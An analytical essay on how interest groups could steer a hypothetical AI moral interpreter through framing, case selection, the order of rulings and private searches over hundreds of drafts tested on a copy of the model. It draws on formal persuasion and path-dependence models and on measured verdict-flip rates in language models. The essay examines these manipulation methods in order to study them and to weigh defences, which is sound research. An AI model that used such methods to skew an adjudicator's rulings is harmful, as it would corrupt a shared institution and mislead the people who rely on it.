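# How interest groups could steer an AI moral interpreter through framing and choice of cases

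## What an AI moral interpreter is and how a faction could steer it

An AI moral interpreter is an AI system that people treat as the authority on what their shared moral code means. When someone brings it a dispute, it gives a ruling that everyone who lives by the code follows. No such interpreter exists today. The idea comes from speculative work on how a future society might keep its values stable.

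An interpreter of this kind could go wrong even if nobody tampered with the code or the model. A faction is an organised group with a stake in how people read the code and the means to bring many cases. It could choose which disputes reach the interpreter and write the descriptions the interpreter is given. Human courts have long dealt with litigants who do both, but an AI interpreter would have a weakness that no human court has, because a litigant might own a copy of it.

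### Why a society without a ruler would need one

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and he thinks a moral code could fill that role with nobody in charge. The code would require its followers to favor one another. Once enough people lived by it and could monitor and enforce compliance well enough, outsiders would find it in their own interest to join.

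This mechanism depends on people being able to tell who complies. That is easy when somebody steals, but much harder when two sincere followers disagree about what the code requires, since each will see the other as the violator.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) considered a smaller version of the problem in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*. He imagined a community with rules of conduct but no legislature, courts or officials. A small group with ties of kinship and common belief could live this way, he argued, but in anything larger, quarrels over whether someone has broken a rule will "continue interminably" because nobody has the power to settle them. His remedy was to give some person or body that power. He noted that this also makes the judgments a source of the rules, because people who accept a judge's finding that someone broke a rule can hardly avoid accepting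 the judge's view of what the rule is.

Better drafting would not remove the need for a judge. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a later chapter of the same book, Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a motor-car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who wrote the rule never thought about toy cars, so they never decided how much quiet they would give up for the children's sake. Whoever applies the rule has to decide that. Adding rules about how to interpret rules does not solve the problem, because those rules are also general and need interpreting too.

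Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". He also held that rules have a core of clear applications, but his critic Lon Fuller insisted that a rule's wording could never determine an outcome by itself (Schauer 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). If Fuller was right, a faction has more room to steer the interpreter. But even on Hart's view, the interpreter has to choose in some cases.

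### Why the interpreter might be an AI

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) examine how an institution could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to preserve its values. They assume that AGI exists and define it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They discuss what would be feasible and do not argue that anyone should build such a system.

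In their view, written codes hold too little information. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technology creates, whereas a stored mind could answer such questions directly. Before becoming the interpreter, it could spend a long time discussing edge cases with the people whose values it would represent. It could also use a huge archive about them to predict their views on cases nobody had raised.

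Every AI system in the institution could interpret the values for itself, or the other systems could defer to a central interpreter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman lean towards a central interpreter when the values are complex, though they call this speculative. The institution could then devote more resources to getting each interpretation right. Supervisors would have a definite way to check subordinate systems, by testing whether they correctly predict what the interpreter would say. A system in an unfamiliar situation could consult the interpreter. Where the values gave no clear answer, everyone could coordinate on a single judgment call, whereas separate interpreters might gradually come to disagree and then come into conflict. A central interpreter would also be a single point of failure, which they would offset by having several interpreters settle their differences before anyone relies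 on the result.

For an unclear case, the paper suggests starting the stored mind from scratch, giving it the details and taking its conclusion. A judge with no memory of earlier work cannot have drifted because of it, but it still has to learn about the case in hand. The paper concedes that a complex situation allows many different summaries, and that these "could lead to different judgments". It treats this mainly as a source of accidental drift or ambiguity, and part of its answer is to give many copies of the judge different summaries. But if the summary can decide the case, a faction could try to steer the judgment by controlling the summary.

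Starting each case afresh even helps the faction in one respect, because the judge will tend to react to the same text in the same way. Whatever an outsider learns by experimenting on it therefore continues to apply. Human judges are less predictable because they get tired, change their minds and remember who misled them.

### The flood barrier and the chemical plant

To see how a faction might steer the interpreter, suppose the code says that no one may impose a serious risk on others without their consent. An industrial association wants to build a chemical plant beside a town, but the residents have not agreed and the association doubts they would. The association needs a generous reading of "consent", but the plant is a very bad case in which to ask for one.

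So the association starts with a different case. A river district wants a flood barrier that will protect thousands of homes but put a few farms at serious risk if it ever fails. The district posted notices for three months and nobody objected. The association pays for the submission, which asks the interpreter only whether silence after public notice counts as consent. The interpreter rules that it does, which may well be right on these facts. Two years later the association posts a notice about its plant, waits three months and cites the flood-barrier ruling as a precedent, an earlier ruling that binds or influences later ones.

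Case selection means choosing which disputes reach the interpreter, in what order, and which ones to settle or withhold. *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) explains why large organisations do this and individuals mostly do not. A person who goes to court once cares about winning. A "repeat player", such as an insurance company or a tax authority, expects a long series of similar cases and can "play for rules" by settling disputes likely to produce an unfavourable rule and fighting those likely to produce a favourable one. According to a study of car manufacturers and their dealers that Galanter cites, a manufacturer could afford to put $40,000 of lawyers' time into a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted guidelines for the future.

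The association would reason the same way about cases it does not want heard. Suppose a family living next to a leaking solvent depot never saw the notice about it and threatens to bring its own case about silence and consent. It would be in the association's interest to find that family and pay it to settle.

*Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (Schauer 2006) suggests why it might matter that the barrier came first. It argues that a judge who makes a rule while deciding one dispute is legislating for a whole class of disputes, and tends to mistake the dispute in front of her for a typical one. Schauer supports this with the psychology of human judgment. For example, people overestimate the chance of a hurricane if there was one last week. Whether an AI interpreter would make the same mistake is an empirical question.

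Part of the argument does not depend on psychology. Schauer points out that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. A reason with any weight as precedent will therefore apply to cases whose facts the judge has never seen. If the interpreter tried to confine its ruling to flood defences, it would have to explain what is special about them, and the association could dispute that explanation when the plant came up.

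When the plant does come up, the association can use framing, which means changing how a case is worded, ordered and narrated without changing the underlying facts. It could write in the submission that residents raised no objection during the notice period, or that no resident agreed to the plant. Both statements are true of the same three months.

The association can privately test several hundred drafts on a copy of the interpreter, or on a similar model, and file only the one that wins. The interpreter that decides the case never receives the failed drafts. If experimenters have found that models of this type favour whichever side they read first, the association can start with drafts that put its own side first. Researchers measure such weaknesses by the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which a change that should not matter changes the verdict. Even a small weakness is useful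 to a litigant with time for hundreds of attempts.

Steering the interpreter through framing and choice of cases doesn't touch the code, the model or the staff. A faction that rewrites the code, retrains the model or bribes its operators leaves something for an inspector to find, such as altered text, altered weights or a payment. Several of the safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in*, such as digital error correction and keeping copies in many places, protect the stored values from damage. But error correction only ensures that a machine stores its data and runs its programs faithfully. *AGI and Lock-in* says that it doesn't protect against changes that arise when the machine processes data correctly. In the plant case, the interpreter is still bit for bit the one that the society chose.

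### Where advocacy ends and manipulation begins

The parties to a dispute should argue their case. They usually know more about it than anyone else, and an interpreter that refused to listen to them would rule without that knowledge. So the association does nothing wrong merely by trying to persuade the interpreter.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman provide most of a better criterion for manipulation. They might suspect that an AI judge's values have drifted, among other reasons, because its judgment depends on the order in which it meets the arguments, or on other facts about the process that "ought to be irrelevant". They add that the judges themselves should say what is irrelevant. This idea also applies to advocacy. A framing is manipulative if it changes the verdict through features that the interpreter itself would call irrelevant after seeing both versions.

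Suppose the association's draft wins the case because it mentions that the plant will have double-walled tanks. That is honest advocacy, because the interpreter would agree that the tanks affect how serious the risk is. If the draft instead wins because it calls the neighbours "occupants" where an earlier draft called them "families", that is manipulation, assuming the interpreter would agree that the choice of noun should not count.

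The two sentences about the residents' silence are harder to classify. The interpreter might say that they describe the same silence and that its judgment shouldn't depend on which one is used. Or it might say that the second sentence drew its attention to something it had overlooked, in which case the sentence was a legitimate influence.

To apply the criterion, we compare two verdicts and ask whether the difference between the texts should matter. This avoids having to ask the interpreter what influenced its verdict, a question it might answer wrongly. The criterion also does not depend on motive, so an innocent litigant can submit a manipulative framing by accident. Searching privately for a winning draft makes such framings likely even when nobody intends to deceive. A party that rehearses to be clear does no harm, but a search that ranks drafts only by whether they win will select irrelevant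 features as readily as relevant ones.

The criterion has gaps. Someone also has to choose how to word the question about relevance, and the criterion doesn't catch concealment. If the association leaves out a leak at its previous plant, the interpreter would rate the difference between the versions with and without the leak as highly relevant, so the omission would not count as manipulation under this criterion. The omission is still wrong and should be remedied by disclosure.

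The criterion does not detect biased case selection. Every sentence in the flood barrier submission may be fair, leaving no slanted version to compare with a neutral one, and the ruling may be correct. The problem is that the interpreter received a case about a barrier that hardly anyone minded and none about the solvent depot. The rulings as a whole can therefore be skewed even when each is right on its own facts, and an interpreter that starts afresh with each case would have difficulty noticing.

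Strategic choice of cases is not always harmful. In *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, Shahshahani finds in a formal model that a strategic litigator can produce better law than a random selection of cases would, even if her own preferences are far from the ideal rule. This result holds only if her influence over the selection is modest. An association that can buy off inconvenient families may have too much influence.

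### What changes when rulings are final, universal and permanent

Hart compared a supreme court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's word is final, which ends arguments, but the scorer can still be wrong, because having an official scorer doesn't change the scoring rule. Hart was answering Bishop Hoadly's claim that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the real lawgiver. On Hart's view, the players are still playing the original game as long as the scorer mostly follows the settled core of the rule. If bad rulings become frequent and the players accept them, they are playing a different game, which he calls "scorer's discretion".

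This is a fair reply to Hoadly, and it describes a real check on an interpreter that abandons its code. But the check is weaker against steering, because a faction can work within the code's open texture, where no single ruling is plainly wrong and the players have nothing obvious to protest. Also, a legislature can override a supreme court's decision by changing the law. A society with a shared code and no ruler has no legislature, so its interpreter's rulings will be more final than any supreme court's unless the society creates some other way to reopen them.

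When a ruling applies everywhere, people can't compare it with an alternative in use elsewhere. Bostrom observes that when a single state adopts a ruinous system, some of its people can emigrate, competitors can overtake it, and more successful neighbours can serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton would lack these protections. If the whole world has to treat silence as consent, no country can show how the other interpretation works in practice. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce this danger. Central interpretation works against such variety, since its main attraction was that everyone coordinates on one answer.

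A skewed ruling could also become permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible for institutions to pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years. They think it is plausibly good for such institutions to stay open to a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. But they add that an institution very afraid of drift could stop its systems from engaging with any argument that unsettles their values. That institution would protect a skewed ruling as carefully as a sound one.

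A faction will also spend more for a ruling that is permanent. Galanter's repeat players accept a loss today if the rule will help them in later cases, and here there is no end to the later cases. If the ruling on silence will govern every plant, dam and waste site from now on, the association can afford to lose a great deal of money on a flood barrier.

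## Formal models of slanted evidence, repeated asking and the order of cases

An interpreter that reasoned perfectly would give the same ruling whether a submission called the neighbours "occupants" or "families", but a faction could still steer it. Economists, legal scholars and social choice theorists have modelled people who control what a decision-maker learns, the order in which questions come up, and which disputes never come up. Several of these models assume a decision-maker who draws every inference correctly, so they show how much influence is possible without errors in reasoning.

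### Choosing what the judge learns

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask whether one person can gain by choosing what another finds out, when the other knows exactly what the first is doing. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction every time, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The judge minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

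The prosecutor decides what investigation to run, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result, whatever it is. The judge knows which investigation he chose and that he chose it to get convictions.

If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below her standard. If he runs an investigation that settles the question of guilt, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. But he can do better with a worse investigation. His best choice always flags a guilty defendant, and flags an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 of the guilty and 3/7 of the 70 innocent, which is another 30. When the judge sees a flag, Bayes's rule gives her a probability of guilt of

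0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

This just meets her standard, so she convicts. The 40 defendants without a flag are all innocent, and she acquits them. She ends up convicting 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor wants. Little depends on this, since he could flag slightly fewer innocent people and get slightly under 60%.)

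A rational judge has no reason to distrust the flag, because she already takes the prosecutor's motive into account and knows that half of the people who have one are guilty. If she acquitted them all, she would make as many mistakes as she does by convicting them all. Bayes's rule only requires that her beliefs average out to the 0.3 she started with, and they do (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). It doesn't limit how the prosecutor spreads those beliefs around the average. He makes the evidence against a defendant just strong enough to convict, and provides evidence of innocence only for people she would have acquitted anyway.

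The investigation also doesn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. If she acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, she would decide 70 of 100 cases correctly. With the prosecutor's evidence, she correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, which is the same total.

The industrial association could do something similar with a survey. Suppose the interpreter will allow a plant if the residents probably understood the notice, and residents understand such notices in 30% of towns. If the association asked people to explain what the plant would do to them, the answers would show which towns had understood. If it asked only whether they had "heard about the plans", the survey would come back positive in every town that understood and in many that didn't. The association would gain from asking the second question even if it published the questionnaire and every answer.

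The prosecutor's gain depends on the standard of proof. If the prior probability of guilt is p, and the judge convicts only when the probability is at least t, with p below t, the prosecutor can win convictions in at most p/t of cases. When p is 0.3 and t is 0.5, that is 60%. Raising t to 0.9 would lower it to a third, and he could flag only one innocent defendant in 21. But under a standard of 0.9, an honest applicant whose evidence made her claim 80% likely would also lose.

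The prosecutor's gain also depends on the judge having to say yes or no. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the prosecutor may benefit so long as the judge's action is not linear in her beliefs. If she instead imposed a fine of $1,000 for each percentage point of probability of guilt, the average fine would be $30,000 whichever investigation the prosecutor chose. An interpreter could sometimes rule in this graded way, for example by scaling the compensation that the association owes, but it could hardly do so when the question is whether anyone may build the plant.

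Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor reports everything, but they prove that he could not gain more in any other communication game, including games where he can lie or withhold evidence. A 60% conviction rate is therefore the most he can achieve against a judge who understands his strategy and updates by Bayes's rule. Little (2023) assumes this kind of receiver throughout an overview of formal models of persuasion. A faction could exceed 60% against an interpreter that misjudged the strength of a piece of evidence.

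The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's prior. If it were 0.25 and he ran the same investigation, a flag would raise her belief only to 0.44 and she would convict nobody. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who lacks this knowledge. An association with a copy of the interpreter would be much better off than that prosecutor, because it could ask the copy how likely the claim is and adjust the evidence until the verdict changed.

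### When rivals bring out the truth

The prosecutor above has no opponent. The usual remedy for one-sided evidence is to hear the other side, and Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine when this works. They assume that the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a document but not forge one.

Under this assumption, even a single party may reveal everything. Suppose the interpreter knows that the association has a leak record for its previous plant, showing between zero and three leaks. An association with no leaks will produce the record, so a sceptical interpreter will take silence to mean at least one leak. An association with one leak would then rather produce the record than let the interpreter suspect more. The same reasoning then applies to an association with two leaks, so silence can only mean three. The interpreter can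 reason this way only if it knows that the record exists and which ruling the association wants. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the decision-maker is this sophisticated and well informed, competition between parties may be unnecessary.

An opposing party can make up for what the interpreter doesn't know. If each fact in the dispute helps either the association or the residents, and both sides hold all the facts, then one side always has a reason to produce any fact that is still missing. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, for every way the world might be, some party wants the decision-maker to know that it is that way. The interpreter doesn't need to know about the leak record beforehand, because the residents will produce it. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or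 even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and scepticism. Without that opposition, competition is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or badly informed decision-maker.

The residents of a town may want a fact known but have no way to show it. Suppose an independent soil survey costs $50,000 and would be worth $100 to each of 2,000 residents. They would gain $200,000 in total, but none of them would pay for the survey alone, and each can hope that somebody else will. The association doesn't have this problem because it keeps the whole benefit of any study it commissions. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that information is free, and they acknowledge that costs would create this public-goods problem. They also describe an earlier result by Dewatripont and Tirole. When an employer can't observe how hard people work at gathering evidence, and can pay them only according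 to the final decision, two advocates with opposed interests serve the employer better than one neutral investigator. This is some reason to pay for an advocate for the residents before paying for an impartial inspector.

Competition can even reduce the amount of information disclosed. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies, each of which can publish the test results for its own drug or publish nothing. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. The companies' market shares are as follows.

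| | Company 2 conceals | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 conceals** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by concealing, whatever its rival does. A company that publishes usually reveals bad news about its own drug, and the undecided patients then go to the competitor. So both companies conceal and end up with 25% each, when they could have had 34% each by agreeing to reveal. If each company could also publish results about the other's drug, full disclosure would become an equilibrium.

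The same could happen if two chemical firms applied for the same site and each could test only its own design. Even though they would be fierce rivals, the interpreter might learn nothing about the safety of either plant. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the parties want, only if each party could produce by itself every more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. A right to inspect each other's plants would bring the two firms closer to this condition, but it would not fix the residents' lack of money.

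Aköz and Samsonov (2025) model rival interested parties who bargain over what the decision-maker will learn. The association, for example, might find it cheaper to pay the town council to drop the soil survey than to win the argument about the soil.

Some facts can't be verified at all. The residents say they never saw the notice, the association says they did, and each would say so whether or not it was true. Vaccari (2023) observes that a decision-maker can rely on two well-informed opponents when misreporting would do them more harm than good, but that in many situations it wouldn't. Disputes about a moral code seem especially likely to be among these, since they often depend on what somebody intended or whether somebody agreed willingly.

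Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no party can drown out the others by sending piles of useless messages, which amounts to assuming that the decision-maker can process any amount of material without difficulty. An interpreter that can read only a limited amount, or that reads long files less carefully, would not fit this assumption. Experiments with rival AI advocates could test how close actual AI judges come to this ideal.

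### Searching for a winning draft

The models above are about facts, but private search also works on wording. A simple calculation shows why private search is dangerous and what its limits are.

Suppose the association has a weak case, and each wording of it has a 10% chance of winning, independently of the others. If the association tries 20 wordings, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. With 44 wordings, the chance is 99%.

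But independence is a strong assumption. All the drafts describe the same facts, and if the facts are bad enough no wording will help. Suppose instead that 60% of cases never flip however anyone words them, and that in the remaining 40% each wording wins with probability 0.25. A researcher who tried one wording per case would see the same 10% success rate as before, because 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The results of a long search would be very different:

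| Drafts tried per case | Every case alike (0.1 per draft) | 60% of cases never flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% |
| 20 | 88% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99% | 40% |

In the second column, a searcher can't win more than 40% of cases, however many wordings they try. So a flip rate measured with one rewording per case is a poor guide to how an interpreter would fare against a patient searcher. Measuring this requires trying many wordings on each case and counting the cases where the verdict never changes.

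I would not take much comfort from the ceiling, though.

It holds only for cases the association has to bring. If the association can choose, it will run the search on every dispute it has and file only those that flipped, so it will win nearly everything it files.

The arithmetic also assumes that the variation comes from the wording. Suppose instead that the interpreter rules at random, favouring the association one time in ten whatever the draft says. Twenty tries on a private copy will still produce at least one win 88% of the time, but the winning draft will have only a one-in-ten chance when the association files it with the real interpreter. Search doesn't help against pure randomness unless the association can file the same case repeatedly. With twenty filings, its chance of winning at least once is again 88%. Search is also less effective if the association has only a related model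 to practise on. If half of its winning drafts also work on the real interpreter, the 40% ceiling falls to 20%. However, a searcher who learns from each failure will do better than one who tries drafts at random, and neither column of the table allows for that.

A rational interpreter that knew about the search could allow for it. Suppose 30% of claims like the association's are good, and a single draft sounds convincing 50% of the time if the claim is good and 10% of the time if it is bad. An interpreter that receives one convincing draft should put the probability that the claim is good at 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.07), or 68%. If the draft is the best of 20, the probability is only 33%, because a good claim will almost certainly have produced a convincing draft, but so will 88% of bad claims. An interpreter that accepts claims with a probability above 50% should therefore accept the single draft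 and reject the best of 20, even if the two are word for word the same.

So the interpreter needs to know how many drafts each person wrote. If it doesn't know and assumes the worst of everyone, it will reject honest people who wrote only one. Medical research has a version of this problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention that the major biomedical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any patients. But a clinical trial is hard to run in secret because it involves hospitals and patients, whereas anyone with a copy of the interpreter could run a thousand drafts overnight without telling anybody.

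### The order in which questions arrive

Precedent gives a faction another means of influence, one that needs neither slanted evidence nor clever wording. List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, considers an agent that decides logically connected questions one at a time, with earlier decisions constraining later ones. The agent has an initial leaning on each question, which is the answer it would give if it considered that question alone. It follows this leaning unless its earlier decisions already imply an answer, in which case it accepts the implied answer even if it conflicts with its leaning.

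The plant dispute involves three propositions:

- A: silence after public notice is consent.
- B: if silence after public notice is consent, the plant may be built.
- C: the plant may be built.

Suppose the interpreter leans towards A, towards B and against C. Each leaning is reasonable enough by itself, but they can't all be right, because A and B together imply C. There are six possible orders in which the interpreter could consider A, B and C.

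| Order | First two rulings | Forced third ruling | May the plant be built? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A yes, B yes | C yes | Yes |
| B, A, C | B yes, A yes | C yes | Yes |
| A, C, B | A yes, C no | B no | No |
| C, A, B | C no, A yes | B no | No |
| B, C, A | B yes, C no | A no | No |
| C, B, A | C no, B yes | A no | No |

The interpreter overrides whichever leaning comes up last, so the plant goes ahead in the two of the six orders that end with C. If the order were random, the association would have a one in three chance of winning. If it controls the order, it is certain to win, even though the interpreter's leanings and logic are the same. The association used the flood barrier to get A decided while nobody was thinking about chemical plants. The residents would win if they got C decided before A and B were both settled, but they can hardly ask about a plant that nobody has proposed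 yet.

List proves that this can happen to a single agent if and only if its leanings are jointly inconsistent. An interpreter with consistent leanings would reach the same answers in every order, at least on questions where it leans one way or the other. Consistency would therefore be a real defence, but it is hard to achieve. The inconsistency above is easy to spot because it involves only three propositions. In a code that raises thousands of connected questions, the interpreter's designers might never find the conflicts. A faction needs to find only one, and it can search by asking a copy of the interpreter one question at a time, each in a fresh session.

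Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use the same model to explain framing. They suppose that a person deciding a "target" question first works through some "background" questions, and that the presentation affects their order. A submission that opened with the notice and the three months of silence would lead the interpreter through A and B before reaching the plant. One that opened with the danger to the town would start the interpreter at C. On this account, framing in a single document and the sequencing of cases over several years exploit the same weakness. The account doesn't cover every framing effect. The choice between "occupants" and "families", for example, is hard to see as a change in the order of propositions.

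One might hope to get rid of the problem by using a panel, since *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having several interpreters settle their differences. Unfortunately a panel can have inconsistent leanings when none of its members do. Here is a panel of three that decides by majority:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpreter 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Interpreter 3 | No | Yes | No |
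| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each interpreter's row is consistent. Interpreter 3 rejects A, so it can accept the conditional B without accepting the plant. The majority row has the same pattern that made the single interpreter open to steering. In the working-paper version, List (2002) gives an example with a worse outcome. All three members of a government oppose a tax rise and agree that increasing spending on education, health and defence together would require one. If they vote on the spending first, each increase passes by two votes to one, which commits the government to a tax rise that none of them wants.

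List shows that if members may hold any consistent set of views, all have equal weight, and the panel must answer every question, then no rule for combining their votes question by question can guarantee that order won't matter. A panel has to give up one of these conditions. It could require a supermajority, which for three connected propositions like these means more than two-thirds of the votes, or at least seven members out of nine. Different orders would then never lead to contradictory rulings, but the panel would leave some questions undecided. It could let one member decide everything, but then there would be no point in having a panel. Ordinary majority voting also avoids the problem if the members happen to have views that let them be lined up, say from strict to permissive, so that on every proposition those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it.

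The model treats precedent more strictly than most courts do, because its agent never overrules an earlier decision or distinguishes a new case from an old one. An interpreter that could do either might reach C, notice where A and B had led, and reconsider A. List mentions such a rule, under which the newest leaning prevails and the agent revises earlier decisions to fit. Under that rule, the town would avoid the plant in the first two orders. But people may have relied on the ruling about A by then, and a faction could use the rule to overturn precedents it disliked by bringing the right case late. The model also treats the leanings as fixed, although a good argument about A might change what the interpreter thinks about C.

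### Disputes that never arrive

The agenda-setter in List's model changes the order of a fixed set of questions. A faction with money can also remove some of those questions by settling cases, as Galanter's repeat players do and as organisers of test-case campaigns have done.

Selective settlement can mislead an interpreter that learns from its docket, the list of cases it has agreed to decide. Suppose 100 disputes turn on silence after a public notice. In 20 of them the silence meant agreement, as at the flood barrier. In the other 80 the notice never reached the people it was meant for, as at the solvent depot. If the association settles 70 of those 80, the interpreter hears only 30 disputes, including all 20 in which silence meant agreement. A rule that silence counts as consent would be right in two-thirds of the cases on the docket, but in only one-fifth of all 100 disputes.

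The interpreter could undo the distortion if it knew about the settlements. It would count each depot-like case on its docket as eight, so the 10 it hears would represent 80, restoring the true proportion. But *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead*, a later discussion of Galanter's essay, notes that repeat players often settle such cases with little publicity. It also notes that settling carries a risk, because a repeat player that gives in too easily in one case may face larger demands in the next. If other families learned that the association had paid the family by the depot, they would ask for money too. The strategy works best when the settlements are secret, or when there are only a few bad cases to settle.

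*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) argued that the ordinary economics of settlement is enough to make the cases that reach court unrepresentative, even if nobody is scheming. Suppose a claim is for $100,000 and each side would spend $15,000 on a hearing. If both sides think the claimant has a 90% chance of winning, she expects to net $75,000 after costs and the defendant expects to lose $105,000, so any settlement between those figures suits both. If the claimant puts her chances at 70% but the defendant puts them at 30%, she expects to net $55,000 and he expects to lose only $45,000. No settlement would suit both, so they go to court. Obvious cases therefore tend to settle, and those that reach a judge tend to be ones where the parties disagree about how the judge will rule.

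Priest and Klein also predicted that under certain conditions claimants would win about half of the cases that went to trial. This prediction can fail when the parties have unequal stakes, which Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, list as one of the model's three basic parameters, along with the legal standard and the parties' uncertainty about the quality of their case. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, conclude that most other models of litigation do not support the 50% figure. But they find that the more basic claim, that litigated disputes are not a random sample, holds under nearly all models and that a large body of empirical evidence confirms it.

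Copies of the interpreter would change this result in a way that Priest and Klein had no reason to consider. If both sides can run the case on a copy beforehand, they will usually agree about who is going to win. In the model, disputes that are only about money should then settle, leaving those where somebody wants the precedent. Suppose the association is the claimant in the $100,000 case, and that a favourable ruling would be worth an extra $300,000 to it in later cases while an unfavourable one would cost it $300,000. The defendant cares only about the case at hand. With the same hearing costs as before, and both sides agreeing on the odds, they can settle only if the association's chance of winning is below 55%. Above that, the case goes to the interpreter. The interpreter would therefore hear mostly cases that a repeat player expected to win.

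That is a prediction from a simple model, and the evidence on repeat players in human courts is mixed. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) used data on over 200,000 US federal civil cases and found that suits by individuals went to trial more often, and succeeded less often, than other suits. This fits a model in which individuals vary more than corporations in how costly they find litigation, so it supports the view that who sues affects which cases reach judgment. Khan, in *‘To Have and Have Not’*, examined historical records from civil district courts that included the litigants' wealth and the number of lawsuits each had filed. Repeat players tended to be richer, but wealth made no difference to who won. *A Classic at 25*, a commentary on Galanter's essay and the research it inspired, even suggested that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important in litigation.

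These findings should lower confidence that big organisations generally get their way in court. They bear less directly on playing for rules, because counts of wins and losses don't include the content of the rulings. A company might lose half its cases and still get the one precedent it wanted.

The settlement models also assume that money can end a dispute. The family by the solvent depot might take the association's offer. But people who share a moral code may care about what the code means, and some would refuse any sum to drop a case they regarded as a matter of conscience. Settling would be harder still if the code allowed a neighbour with no claim of her own to bring the depot case, since the association would then have to pay off everyone who might bring it.

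## Experiments on rewording moral questions put to language models

The calculations about private search assumed that a new draft had some chance of changing the verdict. Researchers have measured something close to that chance in language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, by describing the same moral conflict in several ways and comparing the models' answers. An AI moral interpreter made today would probably be built on one of these models.

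In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in eleven ways while keeping the conflict the same. Three rewrites made trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, two changed the narration, and six added a sentence meant to shift the blame. Four other models then decided whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. This gave 129,156 judgments of reworded posts.

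### Separating flips from noise

Language models' output is partly random, so a model can give different verdicts on the same text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore put each original post to each model three times and took the majority verdict as the reference. They counted a flip whenever the verdict on a reworded post differed from this reference. They measured noise as the share of original posts on which the three verdicts weren't unanimous.

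| Model | Not unanimous on original | Flips: trivial edits | Flips: blame-shifting sentences | Flips: changed narration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits flip verdicts about as often as noise does. But their measure gives a high figure for noise, because three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than one new run has to disagree with the majority. If a model wavers between only two verdicts, a fourth run on the same text would depart from the majority between a third and two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree, or about 3% to 5.5% of the time here. Trivial edits therefore probably do change a few verdicts.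 However, they shift verdicts about equally in both directions, and a faction would gain from them only by trying many. Changing the narration flips verdicts far more often than noise does on either measure.

### Changing the narration

One of the two narrative rewrites put the post into the third person, calling its author "the main person", and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person but removed the forum's slang, and flipped 21.3% of verdicts. For example, it replaced "AITA" (am I the asshole) with "Am I at fault" in a post whose author had said that spousal love is conditional.

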